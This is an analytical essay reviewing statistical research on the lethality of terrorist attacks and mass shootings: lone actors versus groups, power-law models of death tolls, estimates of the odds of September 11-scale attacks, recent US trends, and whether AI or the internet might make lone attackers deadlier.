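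The way the researchers filled gaps in their data may also have made the link between isolation and killing look stronger. When they could not find a fact about an offender, they used the most common answer among offenders of the same type, lethal or non-lethal. The affiliation scores therefore partly reflect whether the person killed, which is the outcome they are supposed to help explain.

Affiliation also doesn't measure how many people took part. Someone who attacks alone after years in a militia can score higher than two friends with no other extremist contacts. The result is therefore better evidence about isolation than about how much an additional participant helps.

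### Larger organisations attack more often

*The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2012) examines whether organisations carry out deadlier attacks as they grow and gain experience. It uses records of 10,335 attacks by 910 organisations between 1968 and 2008, and expert estimates of how large some of these organisations became.

They found that experienced organisations attacked much more often. On average, the delay before the next attack was inversely proportional to the number of attacks so far:

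Δt ∝ 1/k

Here Δt is the delay and k is the number of attacks the organisation has carried out. An organisation that waited 100 days after its first attack would wait about ten days after its tenth. Clauset and Gleditsch compare this to a factory adding production lines. Attacks attract recruits, the recruits form new cells, and the cells plan their attacks at the same time. Each attack takes as long to prepare as before, but the organisation has more of them under way.

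The deadly attacks of experienced organisations killed no more people, on average, than those of beginners. Among 80 organisations with size estimates and at least two deadly attacks, Clauset and Gleditsch found no significant link between an organisation's size and the death toll of its worst attack, after adjusting for how often it attacked. The adjustment is necessary because an organisation that attacks 100 times has more chances of a very deadly attack than one that attacks twice, even if it is no better at killing. Large organisations kill more people in total mainly because they attack more often.

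The result for size is weaker than that for experience. The estimated link between size and severity was positive, at 0.15, but its standard error was 0.16, so the data are consistent with no effect or a modest one. The experts also sorted organisations into very broad size classes. The smallest covered one to 100 members, so a cell of three and an organisation of 90 would count as the same size. And since the study covers only identifiable organisations, it can't show how severity changes when one person becomes a team of five.

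### Why the findings differ

The studies' findings differ less than their headlines suggest, because some studies include attacks that hurt nobody, while others include only attacks that killed someone.

| Study | Comparison | Attacks counted | Who killed more per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips | Organisations and lone actors, 15 countries | All attempted | Organisations, except in the US |
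| McBride and colleagues | More and less affiliated US offenders | All attempted | The least affiliated |
| McBride and colleagues | The same offenders | Those that hurt someone | No significant difference |
| Turner and colleagues | US lone actors and others | Those that killed | Lone actors, mostly by a small margin |
| Clauset and Gleditsch | Larger and smaller organisations | Mainly those that killed | No significant difference |

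The differences between lone attackers and groups are mostly small or absent in the studies that leave out harmless attacks. This suggests that working with others affects whether an attack kills anyone more than how many people a deadly attack kills. Only Phillips both covers countries outside the United States and compares organisations directly with individuals, so his finding that organisations are usually deadlier is the best guide for other developed countries. For the United States, the evidence suggests that lone actors are deadlier, though only slightly when the comparison includes only people who killed someone.

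None of these studies counts the plots that police stopped. The Institute for Economics & Peace found that lone actors in the West were three times as likely to carry out an attack as groups of two or more. So lone plotters can kill more people per plot, even though groups kill more per attack. If 60 of 100 lone plots and 20 of 100 group plots led to attacks, Spaaij's averages would give about 37 deaths from the lone plots and about 32 from the group plots.

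By 2015, lone actors had carried out 25 percent of terrorist attacks in the United States while making up only 6 percent of the perpetrators, according to research cited by Schuurman and Carthy (2023). That is about five times as many attacks per person as other perpetrators. Even if each group attack killed 2.6 times as many people as a lone attack, as in Spaaij's data, lone actors would still have killed about twice as many people each as group members, so a team of five should not be expected to kill five times as many people as one person.

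That factor of 2.6 roughly estimates how much deadlier lone plotters could become if, as some claim, AI could turn one person into a team. If the 100 lone plotters in the example became as deadly as groups but remained as hard to detect, they would kill about 97 people instead of 37. Past attackers rarely had both advantages, because the people who provided the extra skills also made the plot easier to discover. A chatbot might supply some of those skills without adding another person who could give the plot away, although the company that runs it could notice and report the user.

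AI might also do the work of additional members without making any single attack deadlier. Clauset and Gleditsch argued that terrorism can't be mass-produced because people have to plan each attack. They expected that, "without advances in general artificial intelligence", this would hold even for cyberattacks. If AI took over much of the planning, their results suggest there would be more attacks of the usual severity, and so more deaths in total.

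## Estimating the rare attacks that kill many

A small share of terrorist attacks causes most of the deaths, so the average death toll per attack depends heavily on whether the record includes one of them. Martens, Sainudiin and colleagues counted the victims of 37,092 attacks by known groups in the GTD between 1970 and 2011 (*Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks*, 2014). Nearly half killed nobody, and about two-thirds killed at most one person. The 3.5 percent that killed 21 or more accounted for half of all deaths.

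The attacks in these data caused four deaths on average. An analyst who drew 20 of them at random would have a 49 percent chance of drawing none that killed 21 or more, and in that case would badly underestimate the average. The data on lone actors have the same problem on a smaller scale, as the attack in Norway showed.

The spread of death tolls is even less stable than the average. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) covers 9,101 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and June 2006. The average was 4.35 deaths, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, was 31.58. Without the attack on the World Trade Center, which killed 2,749 people, the average would fall only to about 4.05, but the standard deviation would fall to about 13.

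### How a power law works

Human height follows a bell curve, in which values far from the average are almost impossible. A power law makes such values much more likely. Clauset and colleagues calculate that if Americans' heights followed a power law with about the same average as now, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

For deaths in attacks, the power law is:

P(X ≥ x) = (x/x_min)^−(α−1)

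X is the death toll of an attack, and x_min is the smallest toll to which the law applies. Among attacks that kill at least x_min people, the formula gives the share that kill x or more. The exponent α sets how quickly attacks become rarer as the toll rises, so a lower α means more very deadly attacks.

Suppose x_min is 10 and α is 2.4. Of the attacks that kill at least 10 people, 38 percent kill at least 20, because 2^−1.4 is 0.38. About 4 percent kill at least 100, and 0.16 percent kill at least 1,000. Doubling the death toll gives the same ratio at every scale, so attacks that kill at least 200 people are 38 percent as common as attacks that kill at least 100.

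With α at 2.4, the distribution has a finite mean but infinite variance (the square of the standard deviation). Attacks that kill ten times as many people are about 25 times rarer, so each tenfold range of death tolls contributes only about 40 percent as much to the mean as the range below it. These shrinking contributions add up to a finite mean, which is 35 deaths per attack in this example.

The variance depends on the square of the death toll. An attack ten times as deadly counts about 100 times as much but is only 25 times rarer, so each tenfold range of death tolls adds about four times as much to the variance as the range below it, and the total grows without limit. In general, the mean is finite if α is above 2, and the variance is finite only if α is above 3.

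Under this power law, the standard deviation calculated from any real set of attacks will tend to jump whenever a new extreme attack enters the data. This makes the usual margins of error for an average unreliable, because they depend on the standard deviation. The mean is finite, but much of it comes from rare attacks. Attacks with at least 100 deaths make up 4 percent of those with at least 10, yet account for 40 percent of the expected deaths.

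### Fitting the curve to real attacks

If the analyst already knows x_min, estimating α takes one line:

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min)

Here n is the number of attacks with at least x_min deaths, and x_i is each attack's death toll. If three attacks killed 10, 20 and 80 people and x_min is 10, dividing each toll by x_min gives 1, 2 and 8. The natural logarithms of these numbers add up to 2.77, so α is 1 + 3/2.77, or about 2.1. Deadlier attacks increase the sum and so lower α. This formula treats deaths as a continuous quantity. Researchers usually use a version for whole numbers, which gives similar results when x_min is 10 or more.

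Choosing x_min is harder. A value that is too low includes small attacks that don't follow the power law, which distorts the curve, while one that is too high leaves too few attacks to estimate α. Clauset and colleagues tried many values. For each one, they fitted a curve and measured the largest gap between it and the real distribution, then kept the value for which that gap was smallest. Their best fit for deaths had an x_min of 12 and an α of 2.38, based on 547 attacks.

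They concluded that very deadly attacks are not statistical outliers, because the same curve describes them and smaller attacks. Researchers can therefore use the frequency of common attacks to estimate the frequency of attacks too rare to count. The shared curve does not mean that the attackers prepared in the same way or had similar resources.

Clauset and colleagues also offer a simple explanation for the curve. Longer planning lets attackers kill more people, but it also gives them more time to give up and the authorities more time to stop them. Suppose each extra month of planning doubles the possible death toll, but only 38 percent of plots survive that month. Plots that could kill twice as many people would then be 38 percent as common, which is a power law with α = 2.4.

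If 44 percent of plots survived each month instead, α would fall to about 2.2. Among attacks with at least 10 deaths, the share that killed at least 20 would rise only from 38 to 44 percent, but the share that killed at least 2,749 would triple. So if AI helped plotters prepare faster or avoid detection, the deadliest attacks could increase by a much larger factor than ordinary ones. Clauset and colleagues call this a toy model and say several of its assumptions are unrealistic, so the numbers only illustrate how the mechanism might work.

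### The chance of an attack as deadly as September 11

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used the power law to estimate how likely an attack as deadly as September 11 was. Their data, from a database run by RAND and the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism, cover 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. The database records each location separately, so they used the 2,749 deaths in New York instead of the total for the day. They left that attack out when fitting the curve to avoid assuming what they wanted to test.

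A simple version of their calculation starts from the 994 attacks that killed at least 10 people. With α at 2.4, the share of these expected to kill at least 2,749 is:

(2,749/10)^−1.4 ≈ 0.000385

Multiplying by 994 gives about 0.38 expected attacks in 40 years. If attacks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−0.38, or about 32 percent. By this estimate, an attack on the scale of September 11 was unlikely in any given 40 years, but it would not be very surprising.

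The curve matches the rest of the data fairly well. It implies about 104 attacks with more than 50 deaths and 40 with more than 100. Reich and Porter (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, count 102 and 33 in the same database, excluding September 11. The match is looser at 500 deaths, where the curve implies about four attacks but only two were recorded, including September 11.

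If the curve starts at one death instead of 10, the estimate falls from 32 to 18 percent. But that curve underestimates how often deadly attacks kill many people. It implies that 4 percent kill at least 10, while the real share is 7.5 percent.

To measure the uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard drew 10,000 random samples from their data, refitted the curve to each one and averaged the results. They also tried two other distributions, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, whose tails eventually thin out faster than any power law. Statistical tests did not show that the power law fitted better than either.

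| Distribution | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, x_min estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, x_min fixed at 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Their headline range of 11 to 35 percent covers only the central estimates, and the full intervals run from 6 to 67 percent. A check using the GTD gave 53 percent, partly because it uses a broader definition of terrorism and includes a massacre of 1,180 people in Rwanda. For attacks in developed countries, the estimate was 3 percent when the method set x_min and 22.5 percent when they fixed it at 10.

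### How far to trust the curve

Reich and Porter argue that x_min should be much higher. They fitted a more flexible distribution, which includes the power law as a special case, to attacks with more than 10 deaths and estimated a 9 percent chance of an attack on the scale of September 11. The estimate fell to 1 percent when they used only attacks with more than 50 deaths, and close to zero with more than 100. They compare the problem to forecasting extreme rain in the southern United States, where data on ordinary thunderstorms may be of little use for predicting tropical storms. If the deadliest attacks come from a different process, we can't learn how often they occur from hundreds of smaller ones.

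Mohler (2013), in a reply with the same title, found a similar weakness. For one class of attacks, the 40 to 50 deadliest were less deadly than the curve implied. Fitting those attacks separately cut the estimated chance that this class would produce an attack on the scale of September 11 from 37 percent to about 4 percent. The method for choosing x_min favours a good fit in the middle of the tail, where most of the attacks are, over one at the far end.

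Both alternatives rest on few attacks. Reich and Porter had 33 attacks with more than 100 deaths, and Mohler had 43 in the separate part of the curve. In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard warn that flexible curves can follow chance patterns in samples this small. They prefer the power law because it is simple and researchers have proposed mechanisms that could produce it. But they concede that there is no clear statistical way to choose between models that fit different numbers of attacks.

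The published intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. In two of their six tests, the 90 percent intervals contained that answer only 64 and 71 percent of the time.

All these estimates depend on how many attacks take place. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 19 to 46 percent chance of another attack this deadly if there were about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, but only 4 to 12 percent if there were about 400. No such attack took place, but even the 46 percent forecast left a 54 percent chance of that, so ten years without one are little evidence against it. An earlier analysis by Clauset and Young, reported by Dumé (2005) in *Global terrorism follows a power law*, had suggested that one might happen within seven years, but that didn't happen either.

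White (2013) uses the murders of American presidents to show how such forecasts can fail. Three presidents were assassinated between 1865 and 1901. An analyst who extended that rate in 1902 would have expected five more assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was only one. White also points out that a chance of 11 to 35 percent over 40 years is only about one in 100,000 per day, which sounds much less alarming.

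The power law is good evidence that attacks several times deadlier than usual will happen, because many recorded attacks fall in that part of the curve. For attacks as deadly as September 11, the estimate depends mostly on which model is used.

### Applying the curve to lone actors

These data cover all terrorism, and organisations carried out many of the deadliest attacks, including September 11. Deadly attacks in the database rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (2026) likewise attributes most of the increase in deaths after September 11 to the insurgency in Iraq.

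Studies of individual organisations have found similar curves. Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018), in *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars*, fitted a separate power law to the attacks of each of 60 terrorist organisations and found that α clustered around 2.5. But they included only organisations with at least 30 attacks, so the result describes groups that survived for a long time. Most lone actors carry out far fewer attacks.

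The best argument for applying the curve to lone actors and small cells is Clauset and Gleditsch's inference that small organisations are as likely as large ones to carry out a very deadly attack. But their data cannot show whether that holds for lone actors or small cells.

An estimate for lone actors also needs a lower attack rate. Cengiz and Karademir's data include 923 lone-actor attacks between 2010 and 2024, of which about 258 killed someone. If 7.5 percent of those 258 killed at least 10 people, as in Clauset and Woodard's data, there would be about 19 such attacks in 15 years. The worldwide calculation used 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths in 40 years, about 20 times as many per year.

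With 19 attacks and α at 2.4, the curve implies about 1.1 attacks with at least 77 deaths. The actual number was two, Norway and Nice, assuming the dataset includes both. So the borrowed curve looks plausible at this level. The curve also implies an average wait of about 2,000 years for an attack with at least 2,749 deaths.

That last figure is hardly more than a guess, because 19 attacks are too few to estimate α precisely. The standard error of α is roughly (α−1)/√n, which is 0.04 with 994 attacks but 0.32 with 19. A best estimate of 2.4 from 19 attacks would therefore not rule out values from about 1.8 to 3.0. The average wait would be about 70 years if α were 1.8 and about 60,000 years if it were 3.0.

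We also can't assume that α is higher for lone actors, which would make their deadliest attacks rarer. Turner and colleagues found that American lone actors who killed were, if anything, deadlier than other extremists. An analyst can use the borrowed curve for attacks that kill dozens, and perhaps one or two hundred, but should give only a wide range for far deadlier ones.

### The deadliest cases and positions of trust

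Since the curve is so uncertain, it helps to look at the deadliest cases directly. The table lists acts from 1995 to 2020 in which a lone actor or small cell meant to kill and killed at least 80 other people. It includes acts with any motive and counts killings by the same people on the same day as one act. It leaves out cases in which official investigators disagreed about who was responsible, and stops in 2020 because investigations can take years. Some cases from countries with little reporting may be missing.

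| Place and date | Victims killed | Perpetrators | Political motive | Position of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daegu, South Korea, 18 February 2003 | 192 | One | No | No |
| Oklahoma City, US, 19 April 1995 | 168 | Two | Yes | No |
| Germanwings flight 9525, France, 24 March 2015 | 149 | One | No | Yes, co-pilot |
| Dalian, China, 7 May 2002 | 111 | One | No | No |
| Shijiazhuang, China, 16 March 2001 | 108 | One | No | No |
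| Nice, France, 14 July 2016 | 86 | One | Yes | No |

Four of the six attacks had no political motive, so a curve fitted only to terrorism would miss most of them. The Norway attack, with 77 deaths, falls just below the threshold. Lone attackers carried out five of the six, so a very high death toll has not usually required even a small group.

Someone in a position of trust has access that an outsider would have to gain by skill, deception or force. French investigators concluded that the Germanwings co-pilot deliberately killed the other 149 people on board. The airline had given him the training and access he needed, so a chatbot probably couldn't have helped him much. Employers can reduce the danger from trusted staff through medical checks, screening and supervision, but limiting what strangers can learn from an AI model would hardly affect it.

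The table may understate how often the attacker held a position of trust. Investigators from different countries disagreed about whether pilots deliberately crashed SilkAir flight 185 in 1997 and EgyptAir flight 990 in 1999. Counting both would raise the share of cases involving a position of trust from one in six to three in eight. The EgyptAir crash, with 216 victims, would also become the deadliest case in the table.

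Trust can also let someone kill for years without detection. A British public inquiry found that the family doctor Harold Shipman killed 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. His total is higher than any toll in this table, but he never killed enough people in a single day to appear in it.

An analyst should include trusted insiders when estimating how many people one person can kill, but count them separately when judging whether AI makes outsiders more dangerous. Leaving out the Germanwings crash would not lower the highest toll in the table, because the people responsible for the two deadliest cases were not trusted insiders.

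### A ceiling or the largest toll so far

The highest toll in the table is 192, but one person or a small cell may be able to kill more. The record for deaths in an American mass shooting was broken twice in ten years, rising from 32 in 2007 to 49 in 2016 and 58 in 2017, according to Lankford and Silver (2020). Later deaths raised the last figure to 60.

An attack could set a new record for deaths even if attackers become no more capable. Suppose the next 26 years bring as many attacks as the last 26, with the same distribution of death tolls. The deadliest attack is then equally likely to occur in either period, so the chance of a new record is 50 percent, whether or not the tail follows a power law. If the next 26 years brought twice as many attacks, the chance would rise to two-thirds. AI could therefore make a new record more likely just by leading more people to attack.

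How far the record might rise does depend on the tail. If the tail follows a power law with α = 2.4, there is a 27 percent chance that the deadliest attack of the next period will kill more than twice as many people as the deadliest of the last, and about a 4 percent chance that it will kill more than ten times as many. The chance of a tenfold increase would be 9 percent if α were 2 and 1 percent if α were 3.

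A power law has no upper limit, but a real attack can kill no more than the number of people within reach. Mohler calculated that, under the worldwide curve, the deadliest of 994 attacks would have a 5 percent chance of killing more than about 12,000 people and a 1 percent chance of killing more than about 37,000. Mohler asks whether every kind of attack could cause so many deaths. If some could not, a single curve would not accurately describe all of them.

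The existing data can't show where the upper limit on deaths lies. Reich and Porter's distribution has a limit only if its shape parameter is negative. For attacks above 100 deaths, their best estimate was −0.03, which implies a limit of roughly 3,300 deaths, not far above the toll of September 11. But the 90 percent interval ran from −0.45 to 0.25, so the data are also consistent with no limit.

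Even a well-estimated curve would be little help in estimating the risk of the biological attack that worries Rees, in which the harm could keep spreading after the attacker had finished. That didn't happen in any of the six cases in the table. Reich and Porter's distinction between thunderstorms and tropical storms matters even more here, because the number of deaths would depend on how far the harm spread as well as on what the attacker did. An analyst has to estimate this risk separately, by asking what an attacker would need to be able to do and how many people could do it.

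## Testing whether attacks have become deadlier

People who say that lone attackers have become deadlier may mean that attacks are more frequent, that attacks kill more people on average, or that the worst attack has killed more people than any before it. These trends can move in different directions. If attacks become twice as frequent but kill the same number of people on average, total deaths double and the record death toll will probably rise, even though the attackers are no more capable.

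### How records rise by chance

The power law lets us estimate how much the record should rise as attacks accumulate. Among N attacks that each kill at least 10 people, with α at 2.4, the curve implies that N × (x/10)^−1.4 will kill at least x. Setting that number to one gives a simple estimate of the largest toll:

x = 10 × N^(1/1.4)

For the 19 or so lone-actor attacks of this size between 2010 and 2024, x is about 82, and for twice as many attacks it would be about 134. Doubling the number of attacks multiplies x by 2^(1/1.4), or 1.64. The record would rise just as much if the number of attacks stayed the same and each killed 64 percent more people. We therefore can't tell from a higher record alone whether attacks have become more frequent or deadlier.

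An analyst can learn more from how often attacks set new records. If the distribution of death tolls doesn't change, every attack in a series has the same chance of being the deadliest, so the 10th attack has a one-in-10 chance of being the deadliest so far and the 100th has a one-in-100 chance. Several new records late in a long series suggest that the distribution has changed.

### US public mass shootings up to 2019

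The best evidence that attacks have become deadlier comes from public mass shootings in the United States. *Why Have Public Mass Shootings Become More Deadly?* (Lankford and Silver, 2020) covers 165 of these shootings, each with at least four deaths, and compares those from 1966 through 2009 with those from 2010 through August 2019.

| | 1966–2009 | 2010 to August 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Shootings | 109 | 56 |
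| Shootings per year | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| Mean deaths per shooting | 6.2 | 9.1 |
| Median deaths per shooting | 5 | 5 |
| Share that killed at least eight | 15% | 32% |
| Highest toll | 32 | 58 |

Deaths per year rose from about 15 to about 53, a factor of 3.4. Shootings became 2.3 times as frequent and killed 1.5 times as many people on average, so frequency contributed more than lethality. The median number killed per shooting did not change. Lankford and Silver point out that many recent shootings were no deadlier than earlier ones, and that the difference is in the worst cases.

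Two of the last 56 shootings, one in 2016 and one in 2017, set new records for the number of deaths. If all 165 death tolls had come from the same distribution, the chance of two or more new records among those 56 would have been about 6 percent.

One extreme case accounts for only part of the increase in the average. Without the deadliest shooting in each period, the averages would be 6.0 and 8.2, an increase of 38 percent instead of 47. Extreme cases have less effect on the share of shootings that killed at least eight people, because a shooting with 58 deaths counts the same as one with eight.

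Using 2010 as the dividing line is harder to defend. Lankford and Silver chose it because the 2010s had more than three times as many shootings with at least eight deaths as any earlier decade. Picking the date after seeing the data makes a chance cluster look more like a real change. The 1980s, 1990s and 2000s each had five such shootings, so data ending in 2009 would have shown no increase.

But the increase doesn't depend on that dividing line. Across 85 US public mass shootings between 1995 and 2018, each with at least four deaths, deaths per shooting rose by an average of 4.5 percent a year, enough to nearly triple them in 23 years.

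### How a minimum death count changes the trend

Those 85 shootings show either no clear increase in frequency or a very rapid one, depending on the minimum death count. After adjustment for population growth, shootings with at least four deaths increased by about 2 percent a year, which could easily be chance. Those with at least six deaths increased by 6.9 percent a year, and those with at least eight by 13.6 percent.

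A minimum death count can also make shootings look more frequent when they have only become deadlier. Suppose one shooting kills ten people and three others kill three each. A database that requires at least four deaths would include only the first, for an average of ten deaths. If the three smaller shootings had killed five people each, it would include all four, for an average of 6.25. Shootings would seem to have become more common and less deadly, although there were four in both cases and three of them killed more people.

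Averages from different databases are not comparable because the databases count different incidents. A review by the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2021), a policy research centre in New York state, found averages from 1.1 to 8.0 deaths per incident. The lowest came from the Gun Violence Archive, which counts any incident in which at least four people are shot, even if they all survive. The highest came from the magazine *Mother Jones*, which at the time mostly counted shootings with at least four deaths and left out domestic shootings.

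In an update, the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2025) reported 3.7 deaths per shooting since the start of 2023, barely more than the 3.6 between 1966 and 2022. Its database covers public shootings in which several people were killed or injured, with no minimum number of deaths, and excludes gang violence and terrorism.

Even that small difference changes direction as the data are updated. A new search found 25 older shootings that the institute had missed, which added only 19 deaths and lowered the earlier average to 3.4 deaths per shooting, so the recent shootings then looked slightly deadlier. But the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Mass Shooting Factsheet* (2018), last updated on 21 October 2026, now has 52 more shootings and 157 more deaths than the corrected total for 1966 to 2022. If the institute has found no further old cases, the average since 2023 is about 3.0, and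 recent shootings look less deadly again.

Shootings with few deaths are the easiest to miss, especially in older newspapers. These gaps tend to make any later increase in deaths per shooting look smaller than it was, and any increase in the number of shootings look larger.

Decisions about single cases can also change the results. *Mass Public Shootings in America* (Schildkraut, Elsass and colleagues, 2026) counts 20 shootings and 36 deaths in 2025, an average of 1.8 deaths per shooting. It includes the New Orleans attack but not the 14 people who died in it, because none of them was shot. Adding those deaths would raise the year's average to 2.5.

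Total deaths are harder still to interpret, because they can rise when attacks become more frequent, deadlier or both. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, found that public shootings with at least three deaths killed 68 percent more people in 2015–2024 than in the ten years before. The Las Vegas shooting alone caused 60 of the 130 deaths in 2017, the deadliest year.

### The fall since 2023

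Mass killings in the United States have since become much rarer. The AP database, which includes killings in homes, recorded 46 in 2019. It had 42 for 2023 by early December, according to Northeastern Global News' *Texas attacks add to record-setting year for US mass shootings* (2023), but only 17 for 2025 by 2 December, according to Axios' *Mass killings in U.S. fall to nearly two-decade low* (2025). The criminologist James Alan Fox, who manages the database, says in USA Today's *There’s no mass shooting epidemic, but fear epidemic is real* that mass killings fell 60 percent over those two years.

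The killings also became less deadly. The database held 574 killings with 2,989 deaths in December 2023, an average of 5.2. Two years later it held 629 with 3,234 deaths. The 55 additional killings therefore averaged about 4.5 deaths each, close to the minimum of four.

Fox attributes the fall mainly to regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to return towards the average. In the Associated Press article *U.S. mass killings are down in 2025* (Boone, 2025), he describes 2018 and 2019 as an unusual spike. But the average since 2006 is about 32 mass killings a year, so a return to the average would not bring the count down to 17. If mass killings occurred independently at the average rate, the chance of 17 or fewer by early December would be about 1 percent. Something else probably contributed, perhaps the general fall in violent crime since the pandemic, which the criminologist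 James Densley mentions in the article.

Boone gives smaller falls, about 20 percent in 2024 and 24 percent in 2025, which combine to only 39 percent. Those figures fit the Gun Violence Archive much better. Axios reports that the archive counted 659 mass shootings in 2023 and 503 in 2024, and *Mass Shootings in the US Fast Facts* (Boschma, Merrill and Murphy-Teixidor, 2026) puts its 2025 count at 407, a two-year fall of 38 percent. Boone's article may have attached one database's percentages to the other.

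The figures for 2026 are mixed. KTVU's *Shreveport, Louisiana shooting was 7th mass killing in 2026* (2026), which used the Gun Violence Archive, reports seven shootings with at least four deaths by 19 April. The Washington Post's *This year there have been zero public deadly mass shootings*, which used the mass killing database, reports four by 10 May 2025 and 11 by the same date in 2024. So 2026 began worse than 2025. But the Rockefeller Institute of Government's totals imply only about ten public mass shootings by 21 October 2026, half the number in the whole of 2025.

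### Lone-actor terrorism in the United States

In the best-known study of trends in political violence by individuals, *Lone Wolf Terrorism in America*, Hamm and Spaaij (2015) compiled all the US cases they could find from 1940 to 2013. They concluded that lone-actor terrorism was not on the rise "strictly in terms of lethality", but their counts, which exclude 15 police stings, support a more complicated conclusion.

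| | 1940–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 38 | 45 |
| Attacks | 171 | 45 |
| People killed | 98 | 55 |
| Deaths per attack | 0.57 | 1.22 |
| Deaths per attacker | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Deaths per year | 1.6 | 4.2 |

Deaths per attack doubled from the earlier period to the later one, but deaths per attacker fell by half because earlier attackers often struck many times. Three men committed 49 of the 171 attacks before 2001, whereas each attacker in the later period struck once. One attack in 2009 killed 13 people, but without it the later average would still be 0.95 deaths per attack.

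Hamm and Spaaij argue that no decade was bloodier than the 1990s, when lone actors killed 30 people and injured 182. That is true of total casualties and of deaths per attacker, but not of deaths per attack or per year. From 2001 to 2013, lone actors killed about 42 people per decade.

The case for a rise grew stronger in 2016, when a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, nearly as many as the 45 attackers had killed between 2001 and 2013. Adding his attack to theirs would raise the average from 1.22 deaths to about 2.3. Hamm and Spaaij added it to their database, which led to the PBS article *Lone wolf attacks are becoming more common and more deadly*. Neither headline conclusion is a safe basis for a forecast, because one person's attack could change the average so much.

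### Terrorism worldwide

Worldwide data show a steep rise in terrorism and then a steep fall. *Evolution of Global Terrorism* (LaFree and Dugan, 2018) examines more than 141,000 attacks recorded in the GTD between 1970 and 2014. Both total attacks and deadly attacks were highest in 2014, the last year covered. A major reason was the rise of the Islamic State, which carried out five of the 20 deadliest attacks of the period.

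START's later data show that attacks and deaths both fell by roughly half between 2014 and 2019. Deaths per attack changed much less, so total deaths fell mainly because there were fewer attacks. Whether terrorism appears to be growing out of control or disappearing therefore depends on whether a chart ends or begins in 2014. The changes START made to its data collection in 2012 also exaggerate the rise up to 2014.

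These totals are a poor measure of how deadly individuals are, because the growth or decline of the Islamic State could double or halve worldwide deaths even if lone actors killed as many people as before.

Figures for the West are closer to what we need, though they still include attacks by groups. The Institute for Economics & Peace's counts show more deaths per attack in 2025 than in 2017, but the Bondi Beach attack accounts for the whole increase.

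Public mass shootings have become more common in rich countries outside the United States, but the numbers are small. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Introducing the Global Mass Shooting Factsheet* (2026) counts 35 such shootings with at least four deaths in 35 comparable countries between 2000 and 2022. The number doubled from 2000–2010 to 2011–2022, but the second period is a year longer, and with so few cases, chance could explain part of the increase. The institute also lists Australia among eight countries whose first mass shooting came after 2010, but its data start in 2000 and so leave out the 1996 shooting at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in which a gunman killed 35 people.

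### Proposed causes

Lankford and Silver argue that shootings in the United States have become deadlier because more attackers now want fame and believe that killing many people will bring it. In their account, this leads attackers to plan for longer and seek more powerful weapons, which have become easier to buy.

The evidence on fame is suggestive. Earlier research by Lankford found more fame-seeking shooters in the United States between 2006 and 2015 than in the previous thirty years. On average, fame-seekers killed more than twice as many people as other shooters. But researchers infer motives largely from what attackers wrote and said, and recent attackers have left far more of that material online, so the increase may partly reflect better records. Lankford and Silver reply that investigators examined the deadliest early attacks just as thoroughly, and that those attackers could leave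 letters and manifestos. Their reply is more convincing for notorious attacks than for ordinary ones, which attracted less scrutiny.

Their evidence that Americans in general have become keener on fame comes largely from surveys, many of young people. Although such surveys can describe a culture, they can't establish why a few people in it commit murder.

There is also some evidence of imitation. Hamm and Spaaij found signs of copying in a third of their cases, although they had not set out to look for it. Imitation could easily make attacks more frequent, but it would make them deadlier on average only if imitators killed more people than other attackers do, and a count of imitators can't show that. Lankford and Silver report that some shooters tried to exceed the death tolls of earlier ones. If any succeeded, they could raise the record death toll even if most imitators killed no more than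 usual.

Longer planning could plausibly make attacks deadlier, as in Clauset's model, where plots that take longer can kill more people if they are carried out. Lankford and Silver find that the deadliest shooters often planned for a long time, and that long planning went along with more warning signs reported to the police. But they studied only people who went on to kill. Without data on plots that the police stopped or the plotters abandoned, we can't tell whether longer planning raises or lowers a plot's expected death toll.

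In the 85 shootings between 1995 and 2018, deaths per shooting rose as attackers made more use of powerful weapons, and the link is statistically strong. Part of it may reflect intent, since someone determined to kill many people is more likely to seek out such weapons, and the data can't separate the weapon's effect from the attacker's.

Lankford and Silver find the rise in deaths surprising because other changes should have reduced the death toll. Police, medical staff and the public have trained for mass shootings since the Columbine school shooting in 1999, and surgeons now save people who would once have died. If doctors saved more of the wounded each decade, the death counts understate how much more destructive the worst attacks became.

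### The internet as an earlier test

The internet is the closest precedent for AI in these data, because it gave ordinary people much easier access to information and to each other. It seems to have changed how people become lone attackers. Hamm and Spaaij found that before 2001, lone attackers most often became radicalised in an extremist group they later left. After that, they most often became radicalised through online networks, workplaces and the mass media. The share with an affinity for an organised extremist group fell from 63 to 42 percent.

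A matching change in how many people attackers kill is much harder to find. If easier access to information had made most attackers far more capable, the typical mass shooting should have become deadlier, but the median stayed at five deaths and the increase came from the worst cases. That would fit a technology that helps a few determined people and makes little difference to the rest, but it would fit a growing desire for fame equally well. Terrorism worldwide declined after 2014 and US mass killings declined after 2023, while people kept using the internet. If the internet made attackers deadlier throughout, other influences were strong enough to hide the effect.

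These data are evidence against a very large, general effect of the internet, such as a tenfold increase in deaths per attack, but they don't show that it had no effect. Policing, medicine, wars and the supply of weapons also changed over the same decades, so the internet's effect is hard to separate from theirs. For example, the internet may have helped attackers while better policing stopped more of them.

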